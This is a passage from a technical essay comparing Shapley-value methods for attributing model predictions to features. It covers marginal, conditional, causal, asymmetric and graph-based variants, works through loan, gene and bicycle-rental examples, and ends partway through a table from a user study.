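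Few people would list the old score, but it is hard to find a reason for leaving it out that doesn't also apply to her weight. The model ignores both, and both carry information about the output. If ignored variables can receive credit, nothing in the model determines which ones to list. The list could include her shoe size, her employer and her neighbours' incomes, and each addition could change the shares of the features the model does use.

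Marginal values have a related weakness, since they can change when the function changes only on inputs that never occur. If the programmer rewrites the product as $A \times C$, the marginal credit moves from $B$ to $C$, although the outputs are the same for every input that can occur. The conditional shares stay the same after this rewrite, but they can change when ignored variables join the list, which doesn't affect marginal values.

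### Can grouping or a shorter list solve the problem?

One reply is to explain the prediction by groups of related features. Aas, Jullum and Løland suggest computing individual Shapley values and then summing those of dependent features. This makes the results easier to read, but it doesn't undo the effect of the copy. In the product example, $B$ and $C$ together get 1/3, and $A$ still gets 2/3.

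Features have to be grouped before the calculation. If $B$ and $C$ count as one player from the start, that player and $A$ each get 1/2. The Owen value, another rule from game theory, then divides the group's credit among its members, which gives $B$ and $C$ 1/4 each. But someone must decide how closely related two features have to be to form a group. Real features are rarely exact copies, and income may be related to debt, debt to age, and age to almost every other feature. A group total also doesn't show which of the group's members the model uses.

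Grouping features by correlation can miss a variable. In the product example, the output column $Y$ is uncorrelated with either $A$ or $B$, because knowing one of them alone leaves $Y$ equally likely to be 1 or −1. A method that groups correlated features would leave $Y$ as a separate player with 2/3 of the credit.

Another reply is to let the purpose of the explanation decide which features to list. A bank writing to an applicant might list only what she entered on the form, while an auditor might add her ethnicity. This is practical, but two people can then give different attributions for the same score and both be right. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of the same function, where a sensitive feature has an exact copy that isn't considered sensitive. If only one audit includes the copy, the two produce different figures for the sensitive feature.

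Listing only the model's inputs sets no real limit, since anyone can add an input that the model ignores. Listing only the features the model uses is a firmer rule. Conditional values would still differ from marginal ones, because learning an applicant's income would still tell us something about her debt. But the rule would give up the information view's distinctive claim that features the model ignores can get credit. It would also make credit depend on the model's algebra again, which Frye and his co-authors wanted to avoid, since a programmer could take gender off the list by replacing it with a calculation from the other inputs.

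### Shapley Sets

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, propose to let the calculation find the groups. Their method looks for the smallest groups of features whose effects simply add up, and gives each group a single amount without dividing it further. To decide whether two sets of features belong together, it checks whether the effect of knowing both differs from the sum of their separate effects by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$:

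$$\bigl|\,v(S \cup T) - v(S) - v(T)\,\bigr| > \varepsilon$$

where $v$ is measured from the average prediction. The number of steps grows only slightly faster than the number of features, whereas the number of possible sets doubles with each new feature.

For $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ with independent features that average zero, each feature's Shapley value at (1, 1, 1) is 1. Shapley Sets instead gives 1 to $X_1$ and 2 to $X_2$ and $X_3$ as a pair. With conditional filling, it also groups features that share information. If $f = X_1 + X_3$ and $X_2$ is a copy of $X_3$ that the model ignores, then $X_2$ and $X_3$ form a group, and $X_1$ gets the same amount whether or not $X_2$ is included as a feature.

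To test this, Sivill and Flach trained models on data from a known linear function and then trained another after adding a copy of one feature. The average error of conditional Shapley values roughly doubled, from 0.073 to 0.150, while the error of Shapley Sets hardly changed, from 0.071 to 0.074. But they measured error against each feature's coefficient multiplied by its value, which gives an ignored copy no credit, so conditional values were bound to do badly.

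Another of Sivill and Flach's tests is less informative. They generated independent features and used three functions with interactions. Shapley Sets had an error of exactly zero on all three, while Shapley values had errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540. But Sivill and Flach took the correct answer for each feature to be the full value of its group. Any method that divides a group's credit then counts as wrong, so they assumed what they wanted to show.

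The method's main drawback is that it may explain very little. In the product example, $A$, $B$ and $C$ form one group that receives all the credit. The copy no longer distorts the features' individual shares because the method doesn't assign any. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that a single amount for $X_1X_2X_3$ isn't useful as an explanation, though it does show that the features interact. They also found that the groups varied widely with $\varepsilon$ under conditional filling, and they know of no principled way to decide how much correlation should count as a link.

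Shapley Sets also depends on which variables are listed. Suppose the model adds $A$ and $B$, so that each forms its own group and gets 1 at the input (1, 1). Now suppose an analyst also lists last month's score, which the model never reads but which reveals both features. The effect of learning the score does not simply add to the effects of learning $A$ and $B$, so all three variables merge into one group worth 2, and $A$ and $B$ no longer get separate amounts.

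## The argument for following causes outside the model

Under conditional filling, last month's score gets most of the credit for this month's score because knowing the first reveals the second. Yet if a clerk altered the stored score, the applicant's income and debt would not change, and neither would her new score. A pay rise, by contrast, would raise the income on her form and might in time lower her debt. Defenders of the causal view want attributions to reflect this difference. They credit a feature with how the prediction would change if that property of the person changed, including any effects through her other properties.

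In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) start from the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which explaining something means showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, because a taller pole would cast a longer one. The shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height, although an observer can work out either from the other.

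Heskes and colleagues add an argument from psychology. People tend to explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative, and what counts as normal depends on the context. For example, if a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, marginal values explain its predictions for a 13°C autumn day and a 13°C winter day identically. But 13°C can be cool for autumn and mild for winter, so someone who knows how seasons affect the weather might expect the explanations to differ.

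### One model and four causal stories

Suppose two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are always equal and have a mean of 0. The model returns $x_2$ and doesn't use $x_1$, so its prediction at the input (1, 1) is 1 above average. Heskes and colleagues work through a more general version of this example under four explanations of why the features are related: $X_1$ causes $X_2$, $X_2$ causes $X_1$, an unmodelled variable causes both, or each affects the other. The data on the two features look the same in all four cases.

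The model returns $x_2$, so setting $X_2$ to 1 always gives a prediction of 1. The four accounts differ in what happens when someone sets only $X_1$ to 1. If $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ rises too and the prediction is 1. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, or an unmodelled variable causes both, $X_2$ keeps its ordinary distribution and the average prediction stays at 0. Averaging over the two orders gives the following shares, with $X_1$'s share first in each pair.

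| Shapley values | $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | Unmodelled common cause | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Conditional | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Causal | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

A rule that uses only the function and the input data cannot produce the bottom row, because both are the same in all four columns. The last two columns differ only in whether the features influence each other or an unmodelled variable influences both. The function-only view excludes such causal differences, and it also excludes giving 1/2 to $X_1$, which the model ignores. Defenders of the causal view answer that the fault lies with conditional values, which give $X_1$ the same 1/2 even when changing it would not change the prediction.

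The causal view also partly solves the problem of which variables to list. If changing a variable would alter neither the output nor any feature the model uses, the variable gets no causal credit, and listing it leaves the other shares unchanged. This is true of last month's score, and of an ignored copy that is only an effect of a feature the model uses. Listing another cause does change the shares. If $X_0$ causes $X_1$, which causes $X_2$, and all three are always equal, each gets 1/3.

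### Direct and indirect effects

Causal Shapley values let us separate two ways in which a feature can affect a prediction. Suppose the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ joins them, and the features in $R$ are still missing. Heskes and colleagues split the resulting change in $v$ like this:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{S\cup i}, X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr] - v(S)}_{\text{direct effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{v(S\cup i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{S\cup i}, X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr]}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

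The direct effect is the change in the prediction from setting feature $i$ to the person's value while keeping the distribution of the missing features fixed. The indirect effect is the further change from then letting that distribution shift in response to feature $i$.

In the bank's case, suppose again that low income drives people into debt and that nothing else links the two. The average score is 47. If income comes first, giving everyone low income while leaving debts alone lowers the average to 30, a direct effect of −17. Debts then rise in response and the average falls to 18, an indirect effect of −12. If debt comes first, setting income lowers the average from 35 to 10, and this effect is all direct because debt is already set. Averaging the two orders gives income a direct effect of −21 and an indirect effect of −6. Debt's share of −10 is entirely direct.

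Income's marginal share is also −21. Marginal values contain no indirect effects, so they credit the other 6 points to debt, whose marginal share is −16. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values overlook root causes, such as genetic markers, that act mainly through other features.

To compute causal values, an analyst fills in the missing features in causal order, from causes to effects. If the graph of causes has no loops and no hidden common causes, the formula is

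$$p\bigl(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S)\bigr) = \prod_{j\in\bar S} p\bigl(x_j \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(j)$ are the direct causes of feature $j$. Each missing feature responds to its causes, and a known effect reveals nothing about a missing cause.

Analysts rarely know the whole graph, so Heskes and colleagues also allow a partial order. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and decides for each group whether hidden common causes or mutual influence link its members. The known members of a group affect the missing ones only under mutual influence. Marginal and conditional values are the two extreme cases, which arise when all features form one group. Causal values then equal marginal values if hidden common causes link the features, and conditional values if mutual influence does.

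Heskes and colleagues tried the method on records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on a time trend, two seasonal variables and four weather variables, and assumed that season affects the weather. They then compared two days in 2012 with similar temperatures and predictions. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October, when the temperature was 13°C, and 6,241 for 3 December, when it was 13.27°C. The prediction was low for October and high for December. Marginal values explained both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal values divided the credit between season and temperature differently for each day.

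This shows that the method behaves as intended, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are better. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Heskes and colleagues pointed out that the comparison covers two predictions and two features. The calculation also treats the features as jointly normal, which the seasonal variables can't be, since they are the sine and cosine of the date. The appeal to human intuition is untested here too, and Heskes and colleagues say user studies should check it.

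### Giving the root cause all the credit

If $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, splitting the credit equally may seem to give $X_2$ too much. In *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, Gao and Zhao (2024) describe two identical videos on an online platform, one of which is an unauthorised copy of the other. They think all the credit should go to the original.

Asymmetric Shapley values give this answer. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep conditional filling but change the orders over which the calculation averages:

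$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

Here $w(\pi)$ is the weight of the order $\pi$, and the weights add up to 1. Ordinary Shapley values weight all orders equally. Frye and colleagues give weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects. This weighting gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, then $X_1$ always comes first and gets the full credit of 1, while $X_2$ gets 0. An analyst can also put effects first, to see what a cause adds once its effects are known.

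Frye and colleagues tested the method on another neural network, trained to predict high incomes from US census data. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. They divided the network's accuracy over the whole dataset among the features, rather than explaining single predictions. Sex had a fairly small conditional value but the largest asymmetric value, roughly 3% of the accuracy. They consider this large because the network was right in 85% of cases, while always guessing the lower income group would be right in 76%.

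The result reflects how strongly sex predicted later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours. It doesn't show how the network would respond if someone changed only the entry for sex. The result also isn't fully causal, because asymmetric values still rely on conditional filling. For example, parents' wealth could affect both where people are born and how much education they get. Native country would then get credit for predicting education, whether or not it affects education.

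The four causal stories show the same problem. A table by Heskes's co-author Bucur in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* shows that asymmetric values still give $X_1$ 1/2 under an unmodelled common cause. Combining the restricted orders with causal filling corrects the values to 0 and 1.

Dropping symmetry can also make attributions depend on causal arrows that represent no effect. Take a model that returns 1 when two binary features differ and 0 when they match, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. Now suppose the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$ to the causal graph. Nothing in the world or the model has changed, but $X_1$ must now come first, and the asymmetric shares become 0 and 1/2. Causal Shapley values that use all orders stay at 1/4 each. A reviewer raised this problem, and Heskes and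 colleagues cite it as a reason to keep symmetry when the causal order is uncertain. They find asymmetric values more defensible when events follow a clear order in time, because people may then tend to blame the root cause.

Even a clear order in time can produce odd results. Frye and colleagues also trained a network to detect epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. They computed asymmetric Shapley values using only the chronological order of the steps. These values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied less than tenfold over the whole recording. This drop correctly reflects that later steps add little once earlier ones are known. But the early steps got the credit because they came first, even though each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a longer process and no part of it is systematically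 more informative than another.

### Crediting arrows instead of features

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* also describes an earlier method, Shapley Flow, which credits the arrows between features in a causal graph. For any line that separates the root causes from the model's output, the credits on the arrows it crosses must add up to the same total. In the example where $X_1$ causes $X_2$, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and the arrow from $X_2$ to the model each carry a credit of 1. A line near the output therefore credits $X_2$, as marginal values do, and a line near the root credits $X_1$.

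This usefully shows both answers on one diagram. But adding up all the arrows would count the same credit twice, so the diagram doesn't give a single number for each feature. The 2026 paper also objects that only features without causes in the graph can introduce credit. If a person's debt depends partly on her income and partly on luck, luck gets no credit of its own. An analyst could meet this objection by adding luck to the graph as a separate cause.

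The paper's method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on one arrow at a time. For instance, fixing the arrow from income to debt makes debt respond as if the applicant's income were low, while the model still receives the income it would otherwise have received. The method treats arrows as the players in the Shapley calculation and averages over all orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's credit is the sum of the credits on its outgoing arrows.

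One of the paper's examples shows why an attribution might follow causes outside the model, although its arithmetic needs correcting. Let $X_1$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $X_2$ be $X_1$ plus an independent amount, also uniform between 0 and 1. The model returns the larger of $X_1$ and $X_2$, which is always $X_2$. At the input (1, 2), the prediction is 2, and the average prediction is 1. $X_1$ and the independent amount are both 1, each 1/2 above its average, so it seems natural to credit 1/2 to $X_1$ and 1/2 to what $X_2$ adds.

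DAG-SHAP gives exactly this, with 4/9 for the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$, 1/18 for the arrow from $X_1$ to the model, and 1/2 for the arrow from $X_2$ to the model. Causal Shapley values give $X_1$ only 1/4 and $X_2$ 3/4, because in half of the orders $X_2$ is set to 2 before $X_1$ is known, and $X_2$ then gets credit for the part it inherited from $X_1$. The paper's values for DAG-SHAP are 3/2 and 1/2, because its calculation starts from a prediction of 0 but uses population averages for the later steps. The calculation also uses 5/4 for one of those averages, when the stated distributions give 7/6.

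The case for DAG-SHAP rests on four axioms:

- Causality: credit depends on how the output changes under interventions and not on correlations.
- Efficiency: the same requirement as Shapley's axiom of that name.
- Externality: a cause can earn credit for what it achieves jointly with its effects.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence and not for what it inherits.

In the paper's comparison with seven other methods, only DAG-SHAP satisfies all four axioms. Asymmetric values, for example, fail externality because they always add a cause before its effects. Someone who holds the function-only view would reject these axioms because they allow credit for a feature that the model ignores but that influences other features. The paper also lists a dummy axiom, but it requires zero credit only for features with no influence of their own on the outcome.

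Arrows with zero strength are a problem for DAG-SHAP too. In the example with two binary features, its definition gives each feature 1/4 if the graph has no arrow between them. Adding an arrow of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$ changes the shares to 1/6 and 1/3. The change is smaller than for asymmetric values, but it happens for the same reason, because the arrow restricts the admissible orders even if it has no effect.

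### Numbers on the form or properties of the person

Heskes and colleagues drop Janzing's distinction between the number in the income field and the applicant's real income so that the relations between her real properties count. One of the reviewers defended the distinction as a way to understand an algorithm rather than causal relations in the world. Frye and colleagues likewise say their own work is distinct from an account of the prediction process. On this reading, both sides can be right. If a clerk mistypes one applicant's income, marginal values correctly describe the consequences, because her debt hasn't changed. If low wages in a region push people into debt, causal values describe the consequences for their scores. Woodward's account of explanation doesn't favour either side, because overwriting a number is also an intervention that makes a difference.

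For some models, though, people care little about the inputs themselves. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, but a doctor who asks why it diagnosed pneumonia wants to hear about fluid around the lung. Sani and colleagues relate the predictions to properties that experts have marked on the images. Their algorithm learns a causal graph from patterns of statistical independence and allows for unmeasured common causes. An ordinary arrow from a property to the prediction means the property is a cause. A double-headed arrow means only a hidden common cause links the two, and a third kind of arrow means the data don't show whether the property is a cause. This method explains a classifier's general behaviour, whereas the Shapley methods divide up a single prediction.

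Another reviewer asked why anyone should intervene on the known features. Existing methods remove features to simulate how the model behaves without them. That requires an assumption about the missing features, but it doesn't obviously require imagining that somebody set the applicant's income. The best argument for the causal view is that people want to know what would have happened if her income had been different.

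Causal Shapley values don't quite answer that question either, because they average over a population instead of following one person. If everyone had high income, one applicant in five would still have high debt, and the average score would be 76. But the refused applicant went into high debt on a low income, and the records don't determine how many people like her would still have high debt on a high income. The share could be anywhere from none to a quarter, depending on how people's debt on a low income relates to their debt on a high one, so her expected score could be anywhere from 75 to 80.

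Gao and Zhao discuss this limit for their own causal measure. Data can show what happens under one intervention at a time, but not which people would be affected under both. Gao and Zhao get a single answer by assuming that people keep the same rank in both situations. For the bank, this means anyone who would have high debt on a high income would also have it on a low one, so the expected score is 75.

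### When changing an input reveals a cause in the world

A bank may also want to know what makes people default on loans, and not only what makes its model predict default. do-Shapley values address this question. They use the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome instead of the model's output.

Causal effects outside the model are harder to estimate than the model's response to its inputs. If poor health lowers people's incomes and also directly causes defaults, records of income and default alone can't show how many defaults higher incomes would prevent. Anyone can still run the model to see how its prediction changes with income. Statisticians call an effect identifiable if a causal graph and unlimited observational data are enough to determine it. Heskes and colleagues note that some effects aren't identifiable even when the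 graph is completely known. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) say in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that the available method for estimating do-Shapley values needs the causal order of the features and can handle only certain kinds of hidden variable.

Sometimes, however, simply changing the model's inputs gives the right answer about the world. Suppose the model predicts the true average outcome for every combination of features. Suppose also that the other features block every link between income and default that runs through common causes, and that income affects none of those features. Averaging the model's output over the other features is then the same calculation as the backdoor formula for the effect of income on default. Gao and Zhao mention a 2021 study by Zhao and Hastie of links between black-box tools and causality.

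Cheng and colleagues ask a more modest question, which is when a response to a changed input shows that a feature is a direct cause. They switch a binary feature from 0 to 1, hold the other inputs fixed, and average the change in output over the data. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

- The model has learned the true probabilities of the outcome.
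- The statistical dependencies in the data match the causal graph.
- There are no hidden variables.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.

The analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect one another. But indirect causes get zero credit, so even in this ideal case, changing the inputs doesn't reveal the indirect effects that should count under the causal view.

Hidden variables weaken the result. If a hidden direct cause has a measured cause or effect, the model may use that measured feature as a stand-in. Some features that are neither direct causes nor stand-ins can then also get a nonzero average. Many of these are independent of the outcome when considered alone, so statistical tests can remove them, but some remain. Cheng and colleagues consider a causal reading impossible if a hidden direct cause has no measured cause or effect.

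Their simulations broadly agree with this. Without hidden variables, their measure of agreement between true direct causes and features with nonzero averages was close to 100%. It was between 84% and 99% with two to six hidden variables that had stand-ins, and between 69% and 74% with six hidden causes that had none. The formula printed in the paper can't give less than 100%, so the measure was presumably the share of true direct causes that the method found, which would not count false alarms.

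The condition that the model has learned the true probabilities is hard to meet, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee it. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated insurance records to predict the cost of damage to a car. Both were 98.6% accurate. For the logistic regression, the six inputs with the largest average attributions all described direct causes. The random forest also responded strongly to the severity of the accident, which isn't a direct cause in the simulation. The attributions described how each model behaved, but only the logistic regression closely followed the simulation's causes.

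### The need for a causal graph

Every method that follows causes outside the model needs causal knowledge that the model can't supply. Frye and colleagues point out that datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features and that the full causal model is almost never known. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs whose relationship could matter. Specifying only a partial causal order takes less work, but experts can disagree about the order, and Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the benefits of their method.

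Learning the graph from data is of limited help. Different graphs can imply the same patterns of independence, so some algorithms return a set of graphs instead of one. The four causal stories are an extreme case because no amount of data on the two features could distinguish them. Frye and colleagues add that the performance of such algorithms varies widely.

The choice of causal graph can determine which feature gets most of the blame. The table shows the refused applicant's causal shares under four graphs of the same records.

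| Why income and debt are related | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|
| Low income leads to debt | −27 | −10 |
| Debt leads to low income | −13.5 | −23.5 |
| An unmodelled variable affects both | −21 | −16 |
| Each affects the other | −19.5 | −17.5 |

Income is the main reason for her low score in three of the accounts, and debt is in the fourth. The analyst also has to decide how far back to trace the causes of her score. If her weight lowered her wages, the graph could include her weight, and then whatever affected her weight. As the graph grew, causal Shapley values would divide the credit among more causes, while asymmetric values would give much of it to the most remote cause in the graph.

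An analyst who can't choose among graphs can report the results for several. Bucur mentions a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in the United States that computed causal Shapley values for three plausible partial graphs. For the refused applicant, the analyst would report that income lowered her score by between 13.5 and 27 points, depending on an assumption that no one can test with the bank's records.

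## The argument that the purpose decides

An analyst who reports a range of causal shares for the refused applicant has already decided to explain her score by causes in the world. In their 2020 paper "True to the Model or True to the Data?", Chen and colleagues argue that analysts should make this kind of decision first. They recommend marginal values for someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves, because those attributions are true to the model. If someone trains a model only to learn about the process behind the data, they recommend conditional values, which are true to the data.

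Two of the paper's four authors, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, had introduced SHAP in 2017 and treated marginal values only as an approximation. By 2020 they regarded both versions as legitimate. Their paper is partly a reply to Kumar and colleagues, who saw the existence of two versions as a serious problem for using Shapley values to explain models. Chen and colleagues answer that each version is meaningful in the right setting. But they write that the goal in most applications is to explain the model itself, and there they side with the function-only view.

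The argument rests on three studies. In the first, the mortality study, body mass index gets conditional credit although the model never receives it. The model is moderately accurate. Given one person who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 77% of the time. This study illustrates the two definitions, but it doesn't test whether either serves anyone's purpose.

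It also shows that "true to the data" is a loose description. In this model, a higher age raises the predicted risk, but higher blood pressure and a larger waist lower it. This describes the model correctly but would be bad medical advice. Conditional values for the same four features showed similar relationships, according to the paper, so a reader who wanted to know what keeps people alive would not have discovered the problem by switching to them.

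### What the loan test measures

The second study uses records from LendingClub, a website where people lend money to one another. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal values and again by conditional values. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time, in the order of each ranking. They considered a ranking better if it lowered the predicted risk faster, and the marginal rankings lowered it much faster.

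The arithmetic of the model explains why. A logistic regression computes the log odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, as a weighted sum:

$$\ell(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Setting feature $i$ to its average $\mu_i$ lowers $\ell$ by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value when $\ell$ is the output being explained. After $k$ changes, the total reduction is the sum of the marginal values of the $k$ features changed. If the ranking starts with the feature that raises the risk most and works downwards, no other ranking can achieve a larger reduction at any step. (If it instead ignores the sign of the values, as one passage in the paper suggests, some of the changes would raise the risk, and the guarantee would cover only the size of each change.)

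Conditional rankings can do badly on this test even with two features. Suppose the model's log odds equal $x_2$, so it ignores $x_1$, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. For an applicant with $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the conditional values are 0.6 for $x_1$ and −0.1 for $x_2$. If she follows this ranking, she changes $x_1$ first, which does not affect her log odds. She may never change $x_2$, because its negative value makes it seem to be helping her slightly, although setting it to its average would lower her log odds by 0.5.

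Chen and colleagues recognise that their result follows from the definitions, and they present it as an example of a use that marginal values suit. The example works because marginal values are the right choice for finding out how the model responds when someone overwrites entries on a form, and conditional values can mislead in that case.

It is less clear that this is the applicant's question. The LendingClub features include age, which an applicant can't set to the average. Changing one real property may also change others, as defenders of the causal view point out. An applicant usually wants to know which specific changes would get her the loan. Suppose the bank approves applicants who score at least 55. The refused applicant would get the loan with a high income, which would raise her score to 60, but not with low debt, which would raise it only to 50. She can't learn this from her marginal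 shares of −21 and −16, but she could learn it from running the model twice, once with each change.

### Finding genes with a sparse model

The third study supports conditional values. Biologists often measure the activity of many genes in patients' cells, train a model to predict how the cells respond to a drug, and use the model to choose genes for further experiments. They care little about the model itself. Many models may fit the data equally well, and a gene is no less interesting because one of them leaves it out. Chen and colleagues conclude that the dummy axiom isn't always desirable.

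Checking a ranking of genes requires knowing which genes matter, so the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated the drug response. The simulated response was the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus random noise. They trained a Lasso model to predict it, ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values over many samples, and counted how many of the 40 genes appeared by each position in the ranking. A random ranking would put about four of them in the first 100 places. Both marginal and conditional Shapley values did better, and conditional values found more of the 40 genes by each position.

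The reason is that when two genes rise and fall together, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. It penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If two genes have identical measurements and need a combined coefficient of 1, the penalty is 1 whether one gene gets all of it or each gets 1/2, so the penalty does not favour splitting it. If the Lasso drops the gene that matters, marginal filling gives that gene zero, while conditional filling gives it credit for the information it carries about the gene the model kept.

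Chen and colleagues then tried a different remedy, the Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. This penalty is 1 if one of the two identical genes has a coefficient of 1 and the other has 0, but only 1/2 if each has a coefficient of 1/2, so the fitted model splits the weight between them. Marginal values for the Elastic Net found more true genes than marginal values for the Lasso, and about as many as conditional values for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the matrices needed for the conditional values took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

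This second result weakens the argument from the first. Marginal values correctly showed that the Lasso ignored many of the true genes. A defender of the function-only view can say that the model was at fault, and that a biologist who wants related genes to share credit should train a model that shares weight among them. Chen and colleagues point out that the Elastic Net was already the more popular choice for this work because biologists were used to reading its coefficients directly. Conditional values still have an advantage when someone can't retrain a sparse model. The response in the experiment was a plain sum of gene activities, which suits linear models, and the paper leaves open which remedy works better beyond them.

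The choice of model also affects attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons of attributions from tree, linear and neural models that make equivalent predictions. When the training data were held fixed, attributions agreed perfectly between models of the same type but often disagreed between models of different types. Someone who picks a tree model over a linear one for its accuracy therefore also picks which features the explanations will cite. Anyone who wants to learn about the world from attributions has to consider the type of model as well as how to fill in missing features.

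Chen and colleagues suggest that the dilemma could be avoided by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. Marginal and conditional values would then agree, but the credit would go to the factors. An applicant might learn that her score was low because of "factor 2", a blend of income and debt.

### Several ways to be irrelevant

A division into two purposes may be too coarse. In the gene study, attributions were judged by whether they found causes of the drug response, but conditional values measure information, and a feature can carry information about the response without causing it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish the possible questions by what it would mean for a feature not to matter. They call each answer a null, by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics. Their main definitions follow.

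| Sense | A feature is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing it while holding the other inputs fixed never changes the model's output |
| Statistical, by itself | its value carries no information about the outcome |
| Statistical, given the rest | its value adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known |
| Risk-based | the best model of a chosen type predicts the outcome equally well without it |
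| Causal | setting it to a different value in the world would not change the distribution of the outcome |

"Functionally irrelevant" means the same as "ignored" in the function-only view. The other four senses concern the real outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults, and three of them don't involve a model.

Raskutti and his co-authors prove that some of these senses coincide under certain conditions. In a randomised trial, a treatment is causally irrelevant exactly when it is statistically irrelevant by itself, because chance alone decides who gets it. Risk-based irrelevance matches statistical irrelevance given the other features if the model class is flexible enough and the measure of error rewards getting the whole distribution of outcomes right. Squared error isn't enough because it only rewards getting the average right.

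Functional irrelevance matches statistical irrelevance given the other features under stricter conditions. The model must reproduce the outcome exactly, with no noise, and the other features must not determine the feature in question. The model's function must also be reasonably smooth, and the feature must be free to vary throughout its range. Real data rarely meet the first condition, and the second fails whenever one feature duplicates another.

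One of their counterexamples shows what happens with duplicates. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ always be equal, and let the outcome and the model both be their average:

$$Y = f(X_1, X_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2$$

Once we know $X_2$, learning $X_1$ adds nothing, and vice versa, so each feature is statistically irrelevant given the other. Neither is functionally irrelevant, because $f(0, 0)$ is 0 and $f(2, 0)$ is 1. We could drop either feature, but not both, and predict just as well.

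If both features have a mean of 0, marginal and conditional filling both give each feature a Shapley value of 1/2 at the input (1, 1). Someone who wanted to know whether a feature was redundant, perhaps to save the cost of collecting it, couldn't find out from either version. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every set of known features, including sets without its duplicate, while redundancy depends only on what the feature adds to all the others.

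Raskutti and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten kinds of data, each with 18 features. In one of them, the features formed chains in which each feature influenced the next and only the last directly influenced the outcome. SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among its features, credited the earlier features even though they added nothing once the last one was known. A variant called MinShap avoids this error by taking a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. But MinShap gave zero to every feature when the features mattered only in combination, because each added nothing on its own.

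They also applied twelve methods to a random forest that distinguished two types of tumour in 461 samples, using 300 molecular measurements. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, because the predicted probabilities changed sharply with it. A method that tests whether a feature adds information given all the others found no such effect. For one microRNA, the pattern was reversed. A biologist could have good but different reasons to follow up each molecule.

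Even this framework merges two questions that others in the debate have carefully separated. It groups the values of Heskes and colleagues with those of Janzing and colleagues as "causal Shapley values", although Heskes and colleagues imagine changing the person and Janzing and colleagues imagine changing only the entries on the form.

### Do different versions help different users?

If the purpose decides, people should do better at a task when they see the version that suits it. There is little evidence on this. The most relevant experiment is in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. In the experiment, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on subjects such as credit, health and fraud. For each case, they saw a model's score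 with one of eight versions of Shapley values, or with no explanation, and decided whether the case was risky. The screen looked the same for every version, and participants didn't know which one they were seeing.

None of the versions reliably improved the accuracy of people's decisions. They did affect how people felt about them:

| Version | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence | Odds of calling the explanation clear |
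|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

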